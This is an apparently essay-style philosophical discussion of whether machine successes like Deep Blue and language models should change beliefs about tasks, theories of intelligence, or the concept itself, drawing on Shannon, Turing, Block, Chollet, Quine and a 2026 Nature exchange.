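# What a surprising AI success should change: beliefs about tasks or the concept of intelligence

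## The choice a surprising machine success forces

When a machine does something that people thought took intelligence, they can conclude that the machine is intelligent, that the work never took intelligence, or that the word "intelligence" ought to mean something else. Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, described a version of this choice in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), before any computer could play a full game. He recommended chess as a first problem for computers, partly because its moves and goal are exact and partly because most people thought skilful play required thinking. A machine that played well would therefore leave people with two options. They could accept that thinking can be mechanized, or they could "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'".

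Shannon's alternative leaves something out. A person who refuses to credit the machine need not touch the concept of thinking at all, because they may simply have been wrong about chess. The gap shows once the reasoning is set out in full. In May 1997 Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games. Many people who followed the match would have accepted each of these claims:

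- Playing chess as well as the world champion requires intelligence.
- Deep Blue plays chess as well as the world champion.
- Deep Blue is not intelligent.

If any two of them are true, the third must be false. Philosophers call such a set an inconsistent triad, and Rapaport (2025) builds a parallel one about chatbots in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*.

Chess is a *task*, work with a stated standard of success, here checkmate under the rules. A *method* is how a person or machine performs a task. The claim that champion chess requires intelligence is a *bridge claim* because it links a task to intelligence or some part of it. The verdict on Deep Blue is an *attribution*, a judgement about whether a particular person, animal or machine is intelligent.

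If "requires" means logical necessity, the bridge claim was false from the start. Shannon described a machine that would play perfect chess by looking up each position in a "dictionary" of correct moves, and few people would call that machine intelligent. It would be impossible to build, because chess has roughly 10⁴³ possible positions. Calculating every line of play to the end is also impractical, because at one variation per microsecond the first move alone would take more than 10⁹⁰ years. People could still reasonably believe that no unintelligent method would work on a machine anyone could build, and a new machine can refute that belief.

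### Four ways to remove the contradiction

Some people stopped denying that the machine was intelligent. Kasparov had done so, at least for a moment, in an earlier match in February 1996, when the computer pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily take it. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he called this "a wonderful and extremely human move". McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, went only part of the way, calling the machine "a 'little bit' intelligent". Other commentators had objected that Deep Blue merely searched blindly through millions of move sequences. McDermott, a computer scientist, replied that any real explanation of intelligence must come down to steps that are not themselves intelligent, such as the firing of a single neuron. If a grandmaster's insight comes from unconsciously comparing the board with 10,000 positions from past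 study, a computer that made the same comparisons would reach the same move, though its method would look laborious.

That reply answers the objection from method, but it does not show that Deep Blue had much intelligence. McDermott also took breadth to be the essence of intelligence, and Deep Blue could neither recognize a chess piece nor talk about the game it had just won. A graded verdict like this one weakens two of the claims at once, since it credits the machine with a little intelligence and implies that champion chess needs less intelligence than people had supposed.

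The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave up the bridge claim. "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," he said in 1996, as quoted in The Spokesman-Review. He thought Kasparov could still be a deep thinker, but that a machine could play chess without deep thought, as an aircraft flies without flapping its wings. McDermott used the same comparison to argue the opposite, that denying Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane really flies.

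In Hofstadter's comparison, flying stands for playing chess and flapping stands for thinking, which is one method among several. In McDermott's, flying stands for thinking and flapping for the human way of doing it. The comparisons differ over whether "thinking" refers to a method or a result, and neither depends on a disagreement about what the computer did or how. Shannon had elsewhere left that question open, writing that the chess machine surely thinks if thinking is a property of outward action and not of inner method.

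One could also deny that the machine does the task. This was the right response to the chess Automaton that Johann Maelzel exhibited in the nineteenth century because, as Shannon recounts, a human master was hidden inside it. (Edgar Allan Poe guessed this, but his argument was bad. He reasoned that a true machine would always win, and the Automaton sometimes lost.) Deep Blue had no hidden player, but Lanier, in *Why the Deep Blues?*, offers a subtler version of the denial. Lanier argues that whenever people imagine a computer to be intelligent, they have dropped from the subject whatever the computer cannot perceive, and that this happened to chess. But the rules define what counts as winning, and Deep Blue won. Chess between two people may well involve more than its result. If so, the bridge claim should have been about that larger activity, which the match did not test.

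Finally, someone can keep asserting all three sentences by changing what "intelligent" means from one sentence to another. They might say that champion chess requires intelligence, meaning the ability to choose good moves, but that Deep Blue lacks intelligence, meaning an understanding of what it is doing. If the word has the same meaning throughout, the sentences contradict each other again, and the choice of meaning only determines which one is false. If choosing good moves is enough for intelligence, Deep Blue is intelligent, and the speaker sounds like Kasparov in 1996. If intelligence requires breadth, champion chess does not require intelligence, and the speaker sounds like Hofstadter. Someone who has only redefined the word can therefore easily be mistaken for someone who has changed their mind.

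Some people still respond by revising the concept of intelligence, and they still have to defend doing so. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a physical measure of intelligence and considers the objection that this redefines the word without showing that machines are intelligent. It argues that the objection assumes a "real" intelligence that the measure misses, even though there is no agreed definition, and that the measure tracks something real even if no such natural kind exists. This reply seems too quick. People who disagree about how to define a word can still notice when someone uses it for something else, and a measure can track a real quantity that isn't the one they were asking about.

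The narrow move is more familiar, and critics call it *moving the goalposts*, which means changing the standard for intelligence after a machine has met it. The term leaves open whether the change is justified. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) offers two explanations for why people replace each test a machine passes with a harder one. They may be changing the tests unfairly to keep a sense of superiority, or they may be learning what intelligence is. Either could produce the AI effect, the tendency to stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once machines can do it. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) describes the resulting impression that intelligence is "whatever machines cannot (yet) do".

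### One remark, four possible changes

After a success like Deep Blue's, people often remark that chess did not need intelligence after all. We need three more terms to show how much this remark leaves out. A *task theory* is a set of beliefs about which methods suffice for which tasks, and so about what machines can do. A *theory of intelligence* is a set of beliefs about what intelligence consists of, given a fixed meaning of the word. The *concept of intelligence* is that meaning, including what the word refers to and the criteria that determine this.

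Four spectators might go home from the 1997 match making the same remark. One, an engineer, has learned that very fast search can beat the best human player, so only her task theory has changed.

A psychologist used to believe that intelligence consists largely in looking ahead and weighing options. After watching a machine do that superbly while being helpless at everything else, he concludes that intelligence must consist in something broader. He now has a new theory of the same thing he was asking about before.

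A columnist who decides to use the word "intelligence" from now on only for creatures that understand what they are doing has changed her concept of intelligence. Chess still requires intelligence in her old sense of the word, and she could say so without contradicting herself.

The remaining spectator, a keen amateur player, thought Deep Blue was intelligent during the games because some of its moves looked inspired. He changed his mind over dinner, when a friend explained how the program chose them. He made his remark about chess afterwards, inferring that chess cannot need intelligence if Deep Blue has none.

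Real speakers are seldom so tidy. They can make several of these changes at once, and their wording is often a poor guide to which ones they have made. Rapaport quotes the historian Thomas Haigh, who writes that people did not declare computers their intellectual superiors; instead "we have collectively agreed that intelligence is not needed to play chess". "Agreed" suggests a decision about what to call things, where Hofstadter's "realize" suggests a discovery about chess, but a single verb is weak evidence. Haigh's stated reason is that chess programs use methods alien to anything plausibly at work in human minds, and a person could give that reason for a new belief about the task or for a new rule about the word "intelligence". The philosopher John Searle's verdict on Deep Blue in 1996, "a hunk of junk", is even less informative, because it denies that the machine is intelligent without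 indicating which of the other claims should be given up.

### Turing's forecast about words

The British mathematician Alan Turing combined two of these changes in a forecast from the same year as Shannon's paper. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) replaces the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would play well enough that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. He also made a different sort of forecast. By about the year 2000, he expected, "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed enough for people to talk about machines thinking and expect no objection.

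The forecast about the game includes a criterion for success. The forecast about words is harder to score, because people could stop objecting to talk of machines thinking for two reasons. Educated people might come to believe that machines think, in the 1950 sense of "think", or they might loosen the word until nobody cared to object. Rapaport treats the change in belief and the change in usage as separate questions, and borrows an example from the logician Martin Davis. People talk about "smart" phones without hesitation and feel no need to add that the phones are not smart in the way people are. This usage spread although hardly anyone changed their opinion about whether phones have minds.

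In 1950, a change in what words meant may have been hard to separate from a change in opinion. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, points out that the Oxford English Dictionary then contrasted a machine with a being that has life, consciousness and will, and applied the word to people who act from habit "without intelligence". Under that entry it was nonsense to say that machines think, so the meaning of "machine" may have had to change somewhat before opinion could. Gonçalves thinks Turing wanted to give "machine" a new common meaning and to widen "thinking" so that it was not tied to the human species. On this reading, Turing's two forecasts nearly coincide, and he used the figures for the game to describe, in round numbers, life in a culture where people routinely talk about thinking machines.

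Turing had also called it absurd to settle whether machines can think through a survey of how people use the words, "such as a Gallup poll". Yet a poll in the year 2000 would be the natural way to check his forecast about words, and counting who objects to "machines think" could not show whether people had changed their beliefs about machines or their use of the word "think".

### Why a forecaster needs to know which changed

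When Hofstadter changed his mind about chess, he gave up an earlier prediction. Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, recalls that Hofstadter's 1979 book speculated that no chess program would ever beat everyone. Hofstadter reasoned that programs that strong would have general intelligence rather than being exclusively chess programs, and would be liable to get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry. The prediction rests on a bridge claim from chess to *general ability*, a capacity that serves across many unlike tasks, including new ones. Davis remembered finding it far-fetched even in 1979.

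Suppose a forecaster in 1997 has a date in mind for the first intelligent machine, by which she means a machine with general ability. If she shares Hofstadter's bridge claim and keeps it, the match brings the date forward to the present. If she drops the claim, the date can stay where it was. She may still revise her expectations about particular tasks, because a method that does better than expected at one task may do so at others. Shannon had hoped that a chess program would act as a wedge for other problems, including translation and logical deduction. If she instead changes her concept of intelligence, her date now refers to a different event. Even if she repeats her old forecast word for word, with the same year, she has made a new one, and the gap between her old and new estimates no longer measures progress.

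Commercial rights can depend on whether a machine counts as intelligent. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) reports that under an agreement revised in October 2025, Microsoft kept the right to use OpenAI's technology first in products until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI and an independent panel of experts verified the declaration. The article also quotes a friend of its author, who thinks most people in 1995 would have said that the systems of 2025 had humanlike intelligence or better. If the friend is right, and if the experts used the ordinary sense of "intelligence" instead of the charter's definition, a panel from 1995 and a panel from 2025 could agree about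 everything a machine can do but disagree about whether it is AGI.

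## What intelligence is taken to be, and what then counts as a change in it

If panels agree about everything a machine can do but disagree about whether it has general intelligence, they are probably using different accounts of what intelligence is. Five accounts recur in the debate. Intelligence depends on what a system does, how it does it, how efficiently it learns, how widely its abilities extend across kinds of goal, or partly on the person who judges it. A new method can reveal something about intelligence on some of these accounts but not on others. We certainly learned something about chess when search turned out to be enough for champion-level play, but whether we also learned something about intelligence depends on the account.

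### Performance

On the performance account, to be intelligent is to succeed at the right tasks. Turing's imitation game is the best-known form of this account, although Turing did not present it as a definition. In the original version, a man gives typed answers to convince an interrogator that he is a woman, and a machine then takes his place. The machine does well if the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing conceded that a machine might lose because its thinking was too unlike a human's, even if it still deserved to be called thinking. He called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine wins. Winning may therefore be enough for intelligence, but it isn't necessary.

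Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave a broader version in 1968, which Chollet (2019) quotes in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defined AI as the science of getting machines to perform "tasks that would require intelligence if done by humans". A task qualifies if people need intelligence to do it. People still need intelligence to play chess well, so chess still qualifies after Deep Blue, and the AI effect does not arise. But long multiplication also qualifies, which makes a pocket calculator a success for AI. The definition does not imply that a machine that performs these tasks is itself intelligent.

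The case for judging intelligence by performance is that people judge each other this way, without inspecting anyone's neurons, and it seems unfair to demand more of a machine. Turing limited his imitation game to digital computers but set no conditions on how they should arrive at their answers, and he designed it so as not to penalise a machine for failing to "shine in beauty competitions".

Human judges are a weak point, though. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote Eliza, a program of about two hundred lines that imitates a psychotherapist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions about them. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports a test in March 2025 in which judges took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, for the human 73 per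 cent of the time, far more often than they picked the actual humans.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block repairs this account by dropping the judge before he attacks it. His improved version defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Because it requires only the capacity, the definition still counts paralysed people and clever people who play dumb as intelligent.

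On any of these versions of the performance account, a system's method is by definition irrelevant to whether it is intelligent. A new method can show that a task is easier or takes fewer resources than people believed, which changes a theory of the task, but only a new performance can bear on intelligence. Someone who says "now that I know how it works, I see that it isn't intelligent" has given up the performance account, perhaps without noticing.

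### Process

Block's attack uses an imaginary machine. Consider every conversation that two people could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words, so the number of such conversations is finite too, and a large team could in principle list all those in which the second speaker makes sense throughout. The team records the list on tape. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints that conversation's second sentence. The questioner types another sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three, and so on for an hour. The argument then runs:

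1. If intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to anything, whatever has that capacity is intelligent.
2. The table machine is logically possible, and it would have the capacity.
3. The table machine is not intelligent. Someone on the team thought of every clever thing it prints.
4. So intelligence is not that capacity.
5. So two systems could respond alike to everything, and one could be intelligent and the other not, because of how they produce their responses.

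Block calls this last claim *psychologism*. Most people want to resist the second premise because of the size of the table. Block takes an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word English sentences and supposes, admittedly at random, that 10¹⁵ of them are meaningful. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

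Block also describes a smaller machine that stores one reply to each possible remark in a branching tree, so that only the questioner's choices multiply the entries. If the questioner types fifty of the hundred sentences, the tree still has 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. If every atom in the universe stored one branch, the machine could answer five remarks but not a sixth, which would need 10⁹⁰ branches.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 1985 that this impossibility weakens the example, since we learn little about the machines that might really pass from one that nobody could build. Block answers that logical possibility is enough, because the performance account is a claim about what intelligence is, which a single conceivable counterexample refutes. Both seem to be right, about different claims. Block refutes the definition, but most people who are impressed by good conversation hold only a bridge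 claim, that no unintelligent method would manage it on a machine anyone could build. The table does not refute that claim, and neither did Shannon's dictionary of chess positions.

One could exclude tables from the definition by adding a condition from the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who held that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential growth of search. Block replies that this concedes his argument, because the amended definition mentions how the machine works. The condition would also need careful wording. A trimmed table with a few of Eliza's tricks might meet it if a method only has to delay exponential growth for long enough, and human beings might fail it if a method has to avoid that growth altogether.

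Another reply to Block, the journal article *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal process. If so, the machine is not a counterexample to the performance account.

In a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin writes that large language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs can be built in practice and need not be bigger than the visible universe. They prove this only if they are unintelligent, and the table example can't establish that they are, because a language model does not store a reply to every conversation.

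Block considers the charge that he has given "intelligent" a new meaning, and answers it with a story about a man called Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both. Jones waits for the first grandmaster's move, plays it against the second, and carries the second's reply back to the first. Anyone who learns of the trick stops admiring Jones's chess, and needs no new definition to do so, because ordinary usage already allows that an impressive performance may come from someone else's intelligence.

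The account does not favour human brains either. Block imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals but turn out to process information quite differently, and he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. Some processes rule out intelligence, but no single process is required for it. The account's main weakness is that Block cannot say what the table machine lacks beyond a certain "richness" of processing, which perhaps has to do with abstract principles of learning and problem solving. The account can therefore rule out some systems, but it cannot yet establish that a system is intelligent.

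On this account, a new method matters most. Finding out how a machine works can overturn an attribution of intelligence without changing the concept, as with Jones. But if a machine succeeds by a method that is unlike ours and is not an echo, people have learned of another way to be intelligent, and they should broaden their theory of intelligence.

### Learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, sees intelligence as the ability to acquire skills and treats the skills themselves as its output. A person who plays chess well had to learn it, and whatever let her learn chess would have let her learn many other things. This is why we can infer intelligence from chess skill in people. The inference fails for a machine whose builders programmed the skill in directly or used enormous amounts of training data to produce it. Chollet says the intelligence then belongs to the researchers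 who built the program, and the AI effect is only people recognizing this late. On his view, the only task that demonstrates intelligence in a machine is picking up new skills across a broad range.

The definition makes intelligence a system's efficiency in acquiring skills over a chosen range of tasks, given what it started with, what it was shown and how far it had to go beyond that. Leaving out some weights, one task contributes:

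skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Chollet then averages over tasks, weighting each task by how much we value it and each course of training by its probability. The terms come from algorithmic information theory, in which H(s) is the length of the shortest program that produces s, and H(s | x) is that length when the program is given x as input. S is the shortest program that does the task well enough, and R is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples alone.

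- *Priors* are the share of the solution already present in the system before training: [H(S) − H(S | initial system)] ÷ H(S).
- *Experience* is the relevant new information that arrives in training. At each step it is H(S | system) − H(S | system, new data), summed over all the steps and divided by H(S).
- *Generalization difficulty* is the share of the solution still missing for someone who has both R and the initial system: H(S | R, initial system) ÷ H(S).

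Suppose S is 1,000 bits long. One system starts with 400 of those bits and gets another 300 from training, so the best training-time program is still missing 300. The system's ratio is 0.3 ÷ (0.4 + 0.3), or about 0.43. A second system starts with 900 bits, gets 50 from training and is still missing 50, so its ratio is 0.05 ÷ (0.9 + 0.05), or about 0.05. If both end up equally good at the task, the first has shown roughly eight times as much intelligence in getting there.

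No program can compute H for every string, so researchers have to estimate these quantities or approximate them with a test. Chollet proposed a test called ARC, whose puzzles require only the knowledge of objects, agents, small numbers and simple geometry that he believes humans are born with.

Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, whose case for machine intelligence comes up again below, object that efficiency in learning is not a level of intelligence. In a passage quoted by a commenter on Daily Nous, they point out that a chess master who needed ten years to reach mastery is just as good a player as one who needed a single year. That is true, and Chollet could agree with it, because it compares their skill at chess. The years of study don't matter for predicting which of them would win a chess match, but they matter a lot for predicting which would make more of an unfamiliar game within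 a few months. A forecaster thinking about tasks that machines have not yet tried is usually asking the second kind of question.

Chollet offers his definition as a useful one, deliberately tied to tasks that people care about, and does not claim that it is the one true definition. Under it, a new method of playing chess shows nothing about intelligence, but a new method of learning may show a great deal if it reaches the same skill with less prior knowledge or experience.

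### Many dimensions

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that there is a single scale of intelligence with calculators near the bottom and people some way up, which the accounts so far leave room for. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments, but there are a great many of both and no natural way to list or weigh them.

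The weights can determine whether a machine or a person ranks as more intelligent. Suppose a machine scores 9 out of 10 at mathematics and 2 at practical work, and a person scores 5 at each. If the two count equally, the machine averages 5.5 and ranks higher. If practical work counts double, the machine's average drops to 4.3 and the person ranks higher. Neither weighting is a mistake, and with thousands of kinds of goal there are far more ways to reverse the order.

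Two rules of evidence follow. The first is that a bizarre error on an easy task does not, on its own, refute high ability. Researchers can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by altering it in ways no person would notice, and critics have taken such failures as proof that these systems understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments in which the classifiers were responding consistently to features of the image that people cannot see. People also fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. The second rule is that one excellent score does not prove broad ability. Language models can beat the human average on IQ tests, but those tests at best track wider abilities in humans, and the correlation need not hold for machines.

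That correlation is also the best reason to resist the view. According to *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a general factor lies behind people's scores on different tests, alongside abilities specific to each. Louis Thurstone later argued for seven primary abilities, and a common compromise arranges the specific abilities in a hierarchy under the general one. Scores on such tests predict job performance, success in education and even length of life. A single number that predicts all this in humans can't be a mere artefact of arbitrary weights. I think Chilson and Schwitzgebel's reply is sound for machines, whose abilities did not develop together as ours did, but it doesn't explain the general factor in humans.

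A system's method still matters on this account, but it never disqualifies the system from counting as intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours, either outwardly, in what it does, or inwardly, in how it works. They call AI "strange" in both ways. When a system succeeds by a strange method, people learn that intelligence can take a form they had not met. They should also expect the system to fail in unfamiliar places, because a different process should break down differently. But if it fails across many kinds of goal, it is less general, because generality on this account means only range.

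### The observer

Turing wrote in 1948 that whether we see intelligence in a thing's behaviour depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. We are less tempted to see intelligence in behaviour if we can explain and predict it, or if we see little plan in it. One person might therefore consider an object intelligent while another does not, because the second "would have found out the rules of its behaviour". Rapaport (2026) quotes the passage in *Has AI Succeeded?* and defends the related view that whether we consider a system intelligent matters more than what intelligence really is.

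Rapaport compares the imitation game to a television cooking contest. A judge who hates blue cheese may mark down a dish that others would love, and there is no gold standard of cooking against which to correct the score. There is likewise none for intelligence, apart from a vague comparison with people. The view accounts well for the way opinion divides. Rapaport's "credulous" judges, who include much of the public, chat with a language model and accept it. "Incredulous" judges probe it for features such as initiative, memory, the ability to follow its own plans and concern for truth, and they turn it down. (Rapaport adds that models improve almost daily, so parts of the list may already be out of date.)

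Block had asked decades earlier whether it could really depend on the gullibility of the interrogators whether a machine thinks. Rapaport can answer that incredulous judges set a higher bar, and does advise people to err on the side of incredulity. But a judge who works through a list of required features is applying a standard, and the verdict then depends mostly on that standard, where the observer account had made it depend on the judge. The account seems better at explaining why people attribute intelligence and later withdraw the attribution than at explaining what they are attributing.

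Turing's remark and Rapaport's view also differ on whether a system's methods matter. For Turing, a machine can stop seeming intelligent once we learn the rules of its behaviour, although nothing in the machine has changed. This happened over dinner to the amateur player who had admired Deep Blue's moves. Rapaport's judge sees only the output, and how the system produced it is irrelevant to the verdict.

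### One system under five accounts

Imagine a language model in 2026 that has proved several famous theorems and converses fluently, but cannot do some ordinary jobs. It can't clean a hotel room, and if it runs the hotel's front desk for a month, it loses track of what it has promised to whom.

On the performance account, a system that can prove theorems but can't clean a room or run a front desk has a strong claim to intelligence. Turing's game deliberately leaves out room-cleaning, and theorem-proving is plainly on Minsky's list of tasks that require intelligence. But running a front desk is also on that list, so Minsky's programme is unfinished.

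Block's reason for dismissing the table machine does not apply to a model that proves a theorem nobody had proved before, because nobody can have written the proof down for it to repeat. This removes one objection to calling the model intelligent, but it isn't a reason to call it intelligent. The model may still have assembled the proof from other people's steps, and the process account has no rule for how much of that is too much.

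The proof does not provide the figures needed to apply Chollet's definition. A famous open problem probably has high generalization difficulty, which raises the ratio, but the model was also trained on a vast amount of mathematics, which lowers it. Front-desk work may be a more informative test. If the model gets the few weeks of practice that a new clerk gets and still does not learn the work, that is direct evidence against its intelligence under this definition.

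According to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, the model is superb at some goals and poor at others, and there is no further fact about how intelligent it is overall. The observer account gives a separate verdict for each judge, so a mathematician who has read the proof and a hotel manager who has dealt with the guests could disagree and both be reporting honestly.

| Account | Verdict on the system | What the failed jobs show | Can a new method show something new about intelligence? |
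|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Intelligent, at least in conversation and mathematics | Some tasks remain to be done | No, only about the task |
| Process | Open; not a mere table | Little, until someone explains the failure | Yes, it can overturn an attribution or reveal another kind of intelligence |
| Learning | Open, until someone measures priors and experience | Evidence against, if practice does not help | Yes, if it is a more efficient method of learning |
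| Many dimensions | Very high on some dimensions, low on others | Narrower range, but no refutation of the mathematical ability | Yes, a new form of intelligence and where it may fail |
| Observer | Depends on the judge | They will sway some judges | For Turing, it can change the verdict; for Rapaport's judge, it is irrelevant |

### The 2026 exchange in Nature

Academics have been having a similar argument about real systems. In a February 2026 comment in Nature, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego concluded that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. They started from a common informal definition, under which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They required both breadth (abilities in several domains) and depth (strong performance within them).

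Johnson describes the three tiers of evidence that Chen and colleagues used. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle, expert tier consists of gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people achieve. Chen and colleagues judged that the leading models had reached the lower two tiers. A model that proves famous theorems would have some claim to the highest.

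This is the performance account with a requirement of breadth. They wrote that when we assess other people, "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads", and they asked for machines to be treated the same way. They answered the objection that language models have no bodies by saying that nobody thought less of the physicist Stephen Hawking's intelligence because he communicated through synthesized speech. Others object that models do not set their own goals. They replied that the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a source of accurate answers that speaks only when asked, would still count as intelligent.

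Their answer about bodies fits poorly with their definition. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, pointed out that they define general intelligence by what humans can do, but reject bodily skills as a requirement because such a requirement shows an anthropocentric bias. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes a similar shift from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". A reader could accept that the models have general intelligence in some reasonable sense and still doubt that they meet the human-based definition.

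In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus press the charge of redefinition much harder. They argue that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence in unfamiliar environments, and that Chen and colleagues have replaced this with success on tests. Here the sceptics are the ones accusing others of moving the goalposts, by making AGI easier to reach.

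They also argue that process matters, since similar behaviour can come from very different mechanisms. Their main example is an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched, but where the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models tended to classify with confidence. This is a good reason to trust the models less, but it illustrates the argument about process poorly, because someone who judged only by performance would also see the unwarranted confidence in the output and count it against the models.

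Quattrociocchi and colleagues discount the proofs that models had found by early 2026, partly because some of the open problems were obscure and partly because the models were searching and recombining known techniques. If a model proved famous theorems, the objection about obscurity would not apply, but the one about recombination still might, though human mathematicians also build new proofs out of old techniques.

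Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, another reply published in Nature, relies on process alone. Chen and colleagues compare people and language models by their outputs, treating both as black boxes. Vannacci objects that only people are black boxes. We have no explanation of what people do that could replace intelligence, and the concept of intelligence comes from the human case. For language models we do have another explanation, the statistical prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word). Vannacci says that establishing that a machine is intelligent would require evidence that its known mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour.

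This turns Turing's observation about human psychology into a rule. Turing noticed that people stop seeing intelligence in a thing once they know how it works, and Vannacci holds that they are right to stop. Against this, Rapaport argues that saying a language model predicts the next word is like saying a writer is firing neurons, which is true, but the writer is also writing an essay. A complete account at one level need not compete with an account at another. Vannacci's condition also means that no theorem could ever count as evidence that a language model is intelligent. The model produces everything it writes by predicting tokens, so the mechanism accounts for a proof of a famous theorem in the same sense that it accounts for a shopping list.

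## Telling a new belief about intelligence from a new meaning of the word

Under Vannacci's rule, nothing counts as intelligent if a known mechanism fully explains its behaviour. This could be a belief about what intelligence is or a proposal about how to use the word, and people who argue over such rules rarely say which they mean. The four spectators of 1997 were easy to tell apart only because the story included their private thoughts. We have only what real speakers say and do, and some philosophers doubt there is anything more to find.

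### Replacing a vague concept with an exact one

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that science often advances by replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one that serves the same purposes better. He called this *explication*. In 1950 he set out four requirements for the replacement: it should resemble the old concept, have exact rules of use, help state general laws, and be as simple as the other three allow. The resemblance need not be close. "Fish" once covered whales, and zoologists adopted a narrower concept because the remaining animals share far more with each other than with whales. Carnap regarded this as a change in the rules of language, although discoveries about animals had prompted it.

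Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing an everyday concept with an exact one changes the subject. People puzzled by an everyday concept want to understand that concept, and an exact substitute helps them no more than a physiology textbook helps someone who sighs that they will never understand the human heart. Jackman (2020), in *Construction and continuity*, traces to this exchange a continuing worry that philosophers who improve a concept seem to lose touch with the people who first asked the question, while those who keep the concept as it was seem only to describe it.

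Chollet's definition of intelligence is an explication in Carnap's sense, and he claims only that it is useful. Strawson would say that someone who wonders whether Deep Blue is intelligent is not asking for a ratio of skill to experience.

*Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) explains why both sides of such a dispute can feel they are keeping the word's old meaning. Any word worth explicating has some "favored contexts" in which its use is already clear, and a good definition preserves those uses and sharpens the others. Two definitions can agree in all of these contexts and differ elsewhere. For "intelligence", the clearest contexts are comparisons between people. One teacher may define it as skill at hard problems and another as speed of learning, but they will mostly agree about which children in a class are clever, because the children have had similar schooling and the quick learners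 have ended up with more skill. The teachers will disagree about a machine that has trained on millions of games. Each may accuse the other of departing from past usage, but past usage supports both definitions equally well.

### Quine's doubt that there is a line

Philosophers have long distinguished *analytic* truths, which hold because of what words mean, from *synthetic* truths, which hold because of how the world is. "No bachelor is married" is analytic. If the distinction is sound, we can ask which kind of claim "champion chess requires intelligence" was. People who gave it up changed the meaning of "intelligence" if they had held it true by definition, but only changed a belief if they had held it as a fact about chess.

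One of Quine's two objections to the analytic-synthetic distinction was that explanations of "analytic" are circular. A sentence is supposed to be analytic if we can turn it into a truth of logic by swapping synonyms, such as "unmarried man" for "bachelor". But dictionaries don't explain what makes two expressions synonyms, because lexicographers only report existing usage, and the other explanations rely on notions such as necessity that need explaining just as much.

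His other argument, about evidence, is that we derive predictions from many beliefs together, so when a prediction fails, we cannot tell from the failure alone which belief was wrong. "Any statement can be held true come what may", Quine wrote, if we change enough of the others, and no statement is immune to revision. After 1997 someone could have kept the bridge claim about chess by crediting Deep Blue with intelligence, or by claiming that IBM had secretly used a human grandmaster. Quine concluded that it makes no sense to divide the truth of a single sentence into a part that comes from language and a part that comes from fact. We would sooner give up the belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street than a law of logic, but only because doing so would disturb fewer of our other beliefs.

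If Quine is right, there is no sharp difference between the psychologist who formed a new theory of intelligence after the match and the columnist who formed a new concept of it, since both revised the same body of beliefs in different places.

*In Defense of a Dogma* (Grice and Strawson, 1956) accepts that people can give up any sentence, but replies that they can do so either by admitting that it is false or by changing a concept in it. Grice and Strawson imagine someone claiming that a neighbour's three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of mathematical logic. We would not believe it, but if the child explained the theory and answered questions about it, we would have to admit that the claim was true. If someone instead claimed that the child was an adult, and insisted that he did not mean advanced for his age or fully grown, we would not understand the claim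 well enough to disbelieve it, and nothing he could show us would make it literally true. Grice and Strawson add that a cautious person would know what to prepare for in the first case but would have no idea in the second.

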